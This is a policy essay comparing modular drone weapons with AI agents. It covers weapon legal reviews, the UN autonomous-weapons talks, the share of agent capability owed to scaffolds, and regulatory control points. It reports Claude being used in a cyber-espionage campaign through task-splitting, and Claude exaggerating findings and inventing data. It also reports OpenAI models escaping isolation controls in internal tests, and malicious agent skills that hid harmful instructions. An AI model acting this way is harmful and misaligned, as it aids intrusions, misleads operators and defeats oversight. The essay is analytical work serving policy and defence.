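Even an owner who hides nothing may have more combinations than anyone can inspect. Suppose an air force has 20 airframes, 15 payloads and four versions of its flight software, and any of them can go together. The number of complete drones is:

20 × 15 × 4 = 1,200

If inspectors could approve each part separately, they would have only 20 + 15 + 4 = 39 items to check.

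Separate approval is safe when the parts affect each other only in ways that the interface standard limits. For example, the standard might set a maximum sideways push from any payload. The payload's manufacturer proves that its product never exceeds the limit, and the airframe's manufacturer proves that its aircraft, with each approved version of the software, stays stable up to the limit:

push from the payload ≤ limit in the standard ≤ push the drone can withstand

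Nobody then has to test the two together for sideways push. The same applies to weight, electrical power and heat. The limit has to suit the weakest airframe, so stronger ones will carry less than they could.

The method fails when the parts affect each other in a way the standard does not cover. A payload's electronics might interfere with the satellite-navigation receiver on one airframe, or a new version of the software might respond too slowly to recoil from one launcher. If each of the 1,200 combinations independently had even a one in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fault, the chance that at least one had such a fault would be about 70%.

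Inspectors can compromise by testing every pair of parts instead of every full combination. There are 300 pairings of airframe and payload, so they need at least 300 tests, a quarter of the 1,200 needed to test every combination. If they rotate the software versions carefully, these tests will also include every pairing of software with an airframe and of software with a payload. They will then find any fault that two parts cause together, but if a fault needs one particular airframe, payload and software version, the tests have only a one in four chance of including that combination.

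The EU's accessory kits for civilian drones avoid much of this problem because they list each compatible drone and leave its software unchanged. The US Army's CLIK standard is more ambitious because it is meant to spare soldiers from certifying each combination.

Both are mainly about safety, and misuse is harder to assess part by part. An inspector could reasonably approve a thermal camera, a release device and a program that follows moving objects, yet together they could find a person at night and drop a bomb on him. Each part would be working as its manufacturer intended, so no limit on weight or power would prevent this. To control the danger, someone has to examine the whole combination or refuse one of the parts.

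### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds more than 170 states. The United States is not one of them, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews.

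Article 36 doesn't define "new". The Red Cross's guide to legal reviews of new weapons includes existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that changes their function. This is a sensible test for modular drones because it doesn't depend on how large the change looks. Moving a laser-guided rocket from a helicopter to a cargo drone takes engineers a lot of work, but a person still chooses the target and the warhead does the same damage. Software that chooses targets may take only minutes to install, but lawyers would then have to ask whether the drone can distinguish a soldier from a civilian, and in what surroundings.

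No legal office will write 1,200 separate opinions, but one could approve a group of combinations for stated targets and conditions and require a new review when a change goes outside them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, uses a similar approach. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to approve most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. A variant of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ enough to create fundamentally different risks. The directive also requires new tests after changes to a system, including checks that a software update has not damaged its safety features.

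This is probably the best existing model for a system whose parts change, because it covers software and doesn't treat the first approval as permanent. But someone still has to decide whether an update is big enough to need a new review, and that will often be the office that wants the update quickly. Other countries can't check the decision, because Article 36 doesn't require governments to publish their reviews. Armed groups won't conduct reviews.

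### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have tried to write international rules for such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Their expert group had to define a weapon that may consist of several ordinary parts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft as of 18 December, describes it as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target without human intervention.

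This wording suits bolt-on weapons because it covers the whole combination, so a government can't avoid it by arguing that the drone, the computer and the grenade are each unremarkable. "Functionally" also suggests that the parts don't have to be in one place, so the wording could cover a drone that fires at targets chosen by a computer on another aircraft. However, the group had agreed on the wording only provisionally, and nothing was final until it had settled everything.

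The definition depends on what the combination can do, which may be impossible to see. A Ukrainian drone with the TFL-1 guidance module probably doesn't meet it, because the operator selects the target before the module takes over. If the manufacturer added software that chose targets by itself, the same drone and computer would meet the definition. An inspector would have to examine the software, and the owner could change it after the inspector left.

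The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report, with a set of elements for a possible agreement, by consensus on 4 September 2026. Governments still interpreted the text differently. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to human judgement and control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed using the work as a basis for a binding treaty.

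On 21 November, the convention's members gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they put off deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the convention decides by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within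 two years* (2026).

A binding agreement would give governments a useful common standard for their weapons reviews. But the convention has no inspectors, so unless the agreement creates some, each government will still decide whether its own combinations comply.

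## How much of an AI agent's dangerous ability comes from its tools

Like a drone, an AI agent is made of parts that its owner can change in minutes. How far the lessons from drones apply depends on how much of the agent's dangerous ability comes from its tools and how much comes from the base model. The best evidence concerns hacking, which researchers can test safely in simulated networks, and ordinary programming, which needs many of the same skills.

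### From a model to an agent

A base model takes in text, and often images, and produces more text. It can write a program, but it can't run one, open a file or visit a website. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, supplies those abilities through a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools, with the inputs each tool needs.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
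3. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the record of the conversation.
4. The scaffold sends the longer record back to the model, which proposes the next step.

The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost. If a user asks why a website is slow, the agent might load a page, read the server's logs and run a timing program, choosing each step based on the last result.

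Between steps, the model retains only what the scaffold sends back to it. The record of a long task eventually exceeds what the model can process at once, so the scaffold has to drop the oldest material or replace it with a summary. These choices can affect an agent's performance as much as its tools do.

*Cochise* (2026), which describes a scaffold for testing network security, notes that every action passes through the scaffold, so the agent can do only what the scaffold allows. A model with no tools can't break into a computer itself, but a person could still follow its advice.

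In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools that other large AI companies later adopted. For each tool, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server. The server gives any compatible scaffold a description of what the tool does and the inputs it needs, accepts calls in a standard format, and returns the results. MCP saves developers from building a separate connection for every pairing of agent and tool, as the US Army's CLIK standard does for drones and weapons.

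Attaching a tool to an agent is much easier than attaching a rocket to a drone. The companies behind the TRV-150 needed four months and new flight software, but a capable model can start using a tool as soon as it has the tool's description. The model does much of the integration work itself, so it is hard to separate the model's contribution to the agent's abilities from the tool's.

### The same model in different scaffolds

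In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five ways to improve a model: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating data. They measured each improvement by its "compute-equivalent gain", which is how much training compute would have to increase to raise the model's score by the same amount. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. But the review also counted fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, so its figures don't isolate the effect of tools.

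A better test is to keep the model the same and change only the software around it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several such comparisons. On one set of programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for programming, but only 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Each model lost 34 points, which is more than the 22-point gap between the two models in either scaffold. In a similar experiment described in *Mingbird* (2026), Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on a test of general assistant tasks. The same model's score differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds.

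Other comparisons show much smaller effects. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), one model's scores on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds, while twelve models in a single scaffold varied by 16.8 points. The range across models was 3.4 times as wide, but if scores are normally distributed, comparing twelve scores instead of five would typically make the range only about 1.4 times as wide.

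*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found no benefit from changing scaffolds. Four models each attempted 58 chains of programming requests in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold, and then in three other scaffolds. None of the 12 comparisons with mini-swe-agent showed a gain, and five showed a clear loss.

These results fit together if a bad scaffold can hold a model back a long way, but a better one adds little once the basics work. A general-purpose scaffold may be a poor place to edit code, whereas the scaffolds in the BOBA study were all meant for programming. The basics also seem to get easier as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives a range of 23.2% to 38.8% for the older model GPT-4o in different scaffolds, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. (The second range mixes two models, so the scaffold's effect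 may be even smaller.)

Extra tools can also hinder an agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a case from the software company Vercel, where an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after its developers cut its tools from 15 to two. One more success in five attempts would produce that rise, so the case is weak evidence that fewer tools are better. It is still a reason not to measure an agent's danger by counting its tools.

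*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) tested one model, alias2-mini, with four scaffolds on 33 challenges from Cybench, a set of security puzzles from professional competitions. The model solved 15 challenges with the best scaffold and 17 across all four. A system that let different scaffolds share their findings solved 19. The gain of four over the best single scaffold is useful but modest, and some of it may have come from having more attempts.

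Weaker models probably gain more from good scaffolds. *Cochise* reports that simple scaffolds work well with the strongest models in both programming and cybersecurity, while earlier studies found that more structure helped smaller models attack simulated networks of several computers. People using cheap models therefore have more reason to invest in a good scaffold than people using expensive models.

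### Two scores on the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games whose rules and goals an agent must work out by playing. It measures reasoning, exploration and planning, not danger. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That run used an adapted setup. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%. ARC Prize's table lists Fable at 97.72%, presumably also with an adapted setup, so the setup determines which of the two models ranks first.

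The adapted setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra no new tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier version of the model, explains that the standard setup keeps only the notes the model chooses to save. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

This change helped the earlier GPT-6 Astra even more. Its score rose about 36 points at maximum reasoning effort, from 62.7% to 98.6%, and more than 80 points at low effort, from 17.5% to 98.0%. So even for a single model, the size of the scaffold's effect depends on the reasoning effort setting.

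OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize now reports results from both setups.

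GPT-5.6 Sol scored even higher with a more elaborate scaffold. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of each game as a working program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, with no change to the model. The researchers also reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which helped but can hardly account for a rise of 82 points.

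Less powerful models can do well too. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on a competition version of ARC-AGI-3 with an open model, one graphics processor and no internet access. The agent tested ideas about each game and saved the confirmed rules in files. Frieder also compressed the model and, in one submission, used a version that had been trained further. He concluded that no single component was responsible for the result.

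The model still matters a great deal. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, a gain of about 55 points in less than two months. The adapted setup later raised Astra's best score by less than that.

### Ordinary tools in an espionage campaign

The best-documented real case is from September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic believed the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and that investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

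The group used MCP servers to connect Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to other software, most of it standard open-source programs that security professionals use to test networks. The group's own development work was mainly joining these parts together. Its scaffold divided the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate alone, and kept track of progress across several days.

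Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The percentage doesn't measure how much of the danger came from the model, since much of Claude's work was running other people's tools.

Anthropic concluded that attackers' abilities increasingly come from coordinating widely available tools rather than from technical innovation. But human hackers had been able to download similar tools for years. The new element was a model that could choose between them, interpret the results and keep going with little supervision. Claude seems to have been the least reliable part of the system. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its claims. A stronger model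 might have made the same tools more dangerous.

Anthropic could see only how its own model was used, so the case doesn't show how common such campaigns were. A year later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

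This suggests that an ordinary model with ordinary tools is already enough to increase the number of attacks, though it doesn't show that the two together can do what the strongest models can.

### A jump that came with a new model

The clearest evidence that the model matters is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and initially gave only to selected organisations. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from three to 13 months ahead.

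The index mostly measures exploitation, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI found a clear improvement in this skill, and Anthropic's own tests also suggested one. Progress has continued with other models. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench test and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

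It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws in the first place. The number of serious flaws reported by twenty-one organisations was 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic's programme offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so they may have found more partly because they searched harder. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. When Mythos Preview searched curl, software that had already been heavily checked, including by other AI tools, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

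The difference between models was larger on long tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes continued improvement on security puzzles but significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

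Small improvements in reliability could produce a pattern like this. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is:

p²⁰

If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of finishing a 20-step task rises from about 12% to 36%. A scaffold that detects each failure and allows one independent retry can raise the weaker model's effective success rate per step from 90% to 99%, and its chance of finishing from about 12% to about 82%. Real failures are less independent than this, because a model that misunderstands a problem once is likely to misunderstand it again.

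Tools could still be important despite the Mythos evidence, since tests of exploitation normally let the model run code. The setups also differed between tests, so part of the measured gain could have come from better scaffolds, but the gain looks too large for scaffolds to be the main explanation. In the CSI study, alias2-mini solved at most 19 of 33 Cybench challenges with any scaffold, while Epoch AI describes Mythos Preview as having essentially reached the maximum on that benchmark.

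Strong models can also write tools they lack. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code in a sandbox (an isolated environment). For each game, the model wrote programs to read the board, model the rules and search for good moves. In a maze game with guards, it started with a route finder and later added separate programs for combat and predicting patrols.

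Astra still needed one tool for this, a code runner. But a strong model with a code runner can replace many specialised tools, so a list of attached tools is much less informative than a list of the weapons on a drone, which cannot build its own.

The limits a scaffold sets can also fail. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of the company's research systems and some belonging to others. The tests didn't have the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, so the incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see this. Still, it shows that an agent may be able to reach more than its official tool list covers.

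### Dividing the credit

Tools and scaffolds turn a model's text into actions, and the model largely determines how difficult a task the agent can accomplish. An agent without any tools can only give advice, while one with a much weaker model can still run every tool but will more often choose the wrong one or misread the result. Because a successful attack needs both parts, one could credit nearly all of it to either, just as both the aircraft and the rocket were necessary when the TRV-150 hit a van.

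Researchers can measure what happens when they change one part, but the answer depends on what the other part is. The ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrate this:

| Model | Standard setup | With better memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The total improvement from the top left to the bottom right is 86.6 points. If the model changes first, it adds 49.4 points and the scaffold then adds 37.2, so the model gets 57% of the credit. If the scaffold changes first, it adds 25 points and the model then adds 61.6, so the model gets 71%. Neither order is more correct than the other. (The two rows come from different sets of games, so the exact figures are only illustrative.)

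How much of the variation in success is attributed to the model or the scaffold also depends on which ones the researchers include. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. The model's share was nine times the scaffold's, but it would probably have been much larger if the researchers had added a model from 2023. Adding a scaffold that couldn't edit files would probably have increased the scaffold's share in the same way.

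The same study found that the scaffold had a bigger effect on token use (tokens are the units of text that models process). Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about twice as many attempts with the first scaffold, even if its success rate was no higher, and a measure of danger based only on success rates would miss this.

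A useful estimate of dangerous ability has to name the model, tools, scaffold, budget and task. It may also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public ARC games with Zeng and colleagues' scaffold, but a tester who saw it score 13.3% in July 2026 could reasonably have concluded that it was bad at them.

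## Where controls on AI agents can attach

Regulators can't make such an estimate for every combination of model, tools and budget, so they have to decide which part of an agent to control. Each approach to controlling drones has a counterpart for AI agents.

| Approach to drones | Counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Limits on range, payload or endurance | Extra duties for models above a training threshold |
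| Safeguards built into the aircraft | Capability tests, trained refusals and restricted release |
| Control of attachments | Permissions for tools and review of add-ons |
| Control of the user | Identity checks, usage terms and duties on operators |
| Defence | Email filters, software repairs and other protection for likely targets |

### A threshold on training

The EU's AI Act contains the closest equivalent to a range limit. It places duties on companies that supply "general-purpose AI models", which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

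Training compute appeals to regulators for the same reason as a drone's range. A developer can work it out in advance, and it doesn't depend on the customer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate the figure before the main training run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. For many large language models a simple formula is enough:

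training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold.

The threshold is easier to revise than the MTCR's 500 kg and 300 km thresholds, because the Commission can change it without the agreement of every member state. The Act's underlying standard also rises as the technology advances, because it is defined as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

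The Commission concedes that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer that trains a small model on a larger model's unpublished output must count the compute used to generate that output, but not the compute used to train the larger model. The small model could therefore stay below the threshold even if the larger model is very capable. The total also excludes the compute a model uses when it answers, although more reasoning at that stage greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score.

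The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists access to tools and the number of users among the criteria. Officials can therefore respond when tools make a modest model dangerous, but only one model at a time, and the duties fall on the model's developer even if someone else attached the tools.

### Tools added after training

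A company that modifies another company's model can take on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this should happen only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

For the model in the example, a third of the original training compute is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it on another 6.7 trillion tokens. A company that trained it on another billion tokens would use 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one 20,000th of the original total. A company that gave it a code runner, a network scanner and a long-term memory would use no training compute, so the numerical test does not capture added tools.

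The European Commission deliberately set the bar high. According to its *General FAQ*, most adaptations should fall below it so that developers can build on existing models without excessive paperwork. The one-third figure is only indicative, so officials could argue that a particular tool had significantly changed a model's capabilities, but they would probably struggle because adding a tool doesn't change the model's parameters. Under the guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product may count as the provider of an AI system, and AI systems have their own rules.

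Those rules depend heavily on what the system is for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general chat system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a "high-risk" system because it changed the purpose, even though it did not change the technology. (The paper was written for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.) The high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment and education. A general-purpose agent with a network scanner may have none of the listed purposes, and most of these duties would then not apply to the company that assembled it.

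Schnurr also considers a general system whose provider adds tools and planning, and which then takes on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. He finds the AI Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to this case, because no one deliberately chose to use the system that way. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate legal category and the Commission's thinking about them is still preliminary.

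The EU deals with tools mainly through the model's original developer. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of models with systemic risk, lists access to tools as a source of risk. Companies that sign it must test a model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those they expect customers to use. Their tests must also draw out at least as much of the model's capability as likely misusers could.

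This rule is much better than any that civil aviation authorities apply to drones, since no authority asks manufacturers to test an aircraft with the weapons someone might attach. It also reduces the chance of misleadingly low scores, like GPT-5.6 Sol's in the official ARC-AGI-3 setup.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published testing with the code's requirement. It records measures such as setting flexible token limits in hacking tests and giving a model five attempts at a question. These measures help testers avoid underestimating a model, but they don't replace testing it with the tools an attacker would use.

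The code requires a developer to finish a new safety assessment before releasing a change, such as access to more tools, that materially undermines its case that the model is safe. When an outside company adds the tools, the developer has a "reasonable" time to respond after learning of the problem. The developer may never learn of it if customers run the model on their own computers.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that officials intend to rely first on technical discussions with companies. This approach seems sensible while testing methods are immature, but it will give outsiders little evidence of how strictly the Commission interprets the rules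 on tools.

### Refusals and restricted release

Unlike a drone's flight controller, a model can read a request and refuse it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Because the model chooses each step in using a tool, a refusal can prevent misuse of any tool, even one written after the model was trained.

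Developers can also restrict who gets a model. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. In June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

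The best argument for a staged release is that the benefit can outlast the restriction. Once a company has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the update, a stronger model can't exploit that flaw. The restriction only has to last long enough for the repairs. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, which suggests roughly how long Anthropic could have kept similar abilities out of general circulation on its own. After that, attackers could probably have used another developer's model.

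The EU code lists access for vetted users as one possible safeguard. It also contains a version of the foreign-availability argument that the US Commerce Department used for small drones. Companies that sign the code must protect their models from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption is reasonable for any single model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. But whenever a developer releases a stronger model for download, the code requires less security for every weaker model.

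### Permissions and add-ons

The scaffold is a natural place to control an agent's tools, because every action passes through it. An operator can let the agent read files but not delete them, or require a person to approve each payment. These limits don't rely on the model's judgement, so they can still prevent damage when the model misunderstands an instruction. Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should move towards the "orchestration layer", roughly the software that coordinates agents and the outside systems they use.

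Permissions work well for an operator who wants to prevent accidents, but an attacker who runs the scaffold also sets its permissions, just as the person who arms a drone decides what to attach to it. Limiting an attacker's tools would require controlling the supply of those tools.

In 2013 the governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement added products that create, deliver or control "intrusion software" to their export control list. The control resembles a rule on rocket launchers because it covers equipment for breaking into computers but not ordinary computers. Security researchers objected that the wording would also restrict their work, and in 2017 the governments exempted reporting software flaws and responding to attacks. The control would have done little to stop the hackers who used Claude in 2025, because they relied mostly on open-source programs, and the Arrangement's lists generally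 leave out software that is already public.

Reviewing add-ons in public marketplaces is more likely to succeed, because most customers want the review to work. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security reported on ClawHub, a marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Koi examined 2,857 "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task. It found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious, and 335 of those appeared to belong to one campaign to steal passwords and other data. At the time, anyone whose account on the code-hosting site GitHub was at least a week old could publish a skill.

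Within days, OpenClaw's developers began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google. They blocked skills that the scan classed as malicious and put warnings on suspicious ones, but cautioned that some malicious skills would get through.

The case shows that a marketplace with almost no entry checks can fill up with malicious add-ons, and that one review can find hundreds of them. It is weaker evidence of how well review works against a careful attacker, because a campaign that repeats the same trick 335 times is fairly easy to spot, and because a review can't count the malicious add-ons it missed.

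Add-ons for agents are harder to review than ordinary software in one respect, because a skill can do harm through instructions in plain English, which a scanner designed to find malicious code may not recognise. An update can also make an add-on harmful after it has been reviewed. In 2025 Koi found an email add-on that had been harmless for 15 versions before a new one began sending copies of users' messages to its developer. A reviewer would have been right to approve the first version, just as an inspector can correctly certify a drone whose owner later changes the software.

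Registries could help investigators find out who published an add-on. The official registry for MCP servers, which opened in preview in September 2025, checks that publishers control the names they use but leaves security scanning to other organisations. Remote identification has much the same limitation, because it doesn't report what a drone is carrying.

Marketplace review mainly protects the agent's owner. The malicious skills on ClawHub stole from the people who installed them. Someone who wants to use an agent against another person can write a tool privately or download a legitimate security-testing tool, which a marketplace will still offer even if it removes every malicious add-on.

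### Checking the user

Security work is a good case for controls on users, because the same request can be legitimate from one person and criminal from another. For example, a company may ask an agent to break into the company's own network to find weaknesses. A model that helped everyone with such requests would also help criminals, but refusing them all would deprive defenders of a useful tool.

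In February 2026 OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals who verify their identity better access to its models for security work. Unlike an ordinary export licence, the programme lets OpenAI keep monitoring customers after it approves them. A drone exporter normally can't monitor the aircraft after delivery, but the company that hosts a model handles every request and can suspend an account if its activity becomes unusual.

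Identity checks have the same weakness as checks on drone buyers, because the approved customer may not be the final user. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found attackers using resold access to AI models. A stolen account can also be in a real company's name. Developers could reduce this risk by limiting an approved customer to networks it has proved it owns, which would make the account much less useful to a thief.

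Developers of downloadable models can check users only once, before the download. The Commission's guidelines allow such checks even for models that qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, provided the checks don't discriminate unfairly. The guidelines also allow proportionate licence terms against uses that would seriously endanger public safety. But the open licence lets the first user pass the model on, so a check at the official download page won't identify everyone who gets a copy.

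Operators could have duties of their own. When the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems take effect, organisations that use such a system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs. Similar duties for powerful agents would make sense, because the operator chooses the tools and permissions and often knows more about the task than the developer. These duties would mostly influence companies that have something to lose, and an anonymous criminal would ignore them.

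### When the customer is a government

A developer's usage terms are hardest to enforce against a government. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic sought a rehearing in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation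 Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That ability also makes usage terms enforceable. SpaceX could cut off Russian users of Starlink because it controlled a live service, but an army that depends on such a service has to worry about being cut off too. A government with this worry will prefer a supplier that gives up control, or a model that the government can run itself.

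The dispute shows that usage terms are a poor substitute for law when the customer is a state. The EU's AI Act wouldn't fill the gap, because it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Usage terms may still be useful with other customers, since most can't label a supplier a national security risk.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

In the 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general case against relying on model-level controls. They argue that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on information the model doesn't have.

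Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the criminal doesn't have to show it to the model, so a developer could prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails, which would be absurd. The same problem arises in biology, where most of the questions a terrorist would need to ask are also ordinary questions about biotechnology.

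Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. An email filter, for example, works whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also want developers to measure how much risk a model adds to what people can already do, and to treat attempts to misuse it as an early warning for defenders. They think outside testers should lead this work, because a developer that builds the best possible attack may discover a danger it can't fix and would rather not know about.

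The essay is mainly about misuse and makes some exceptions. Sexual images of children, for example, are harmful regardless of context, so models should refuse to produce them. It also concedes that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society.

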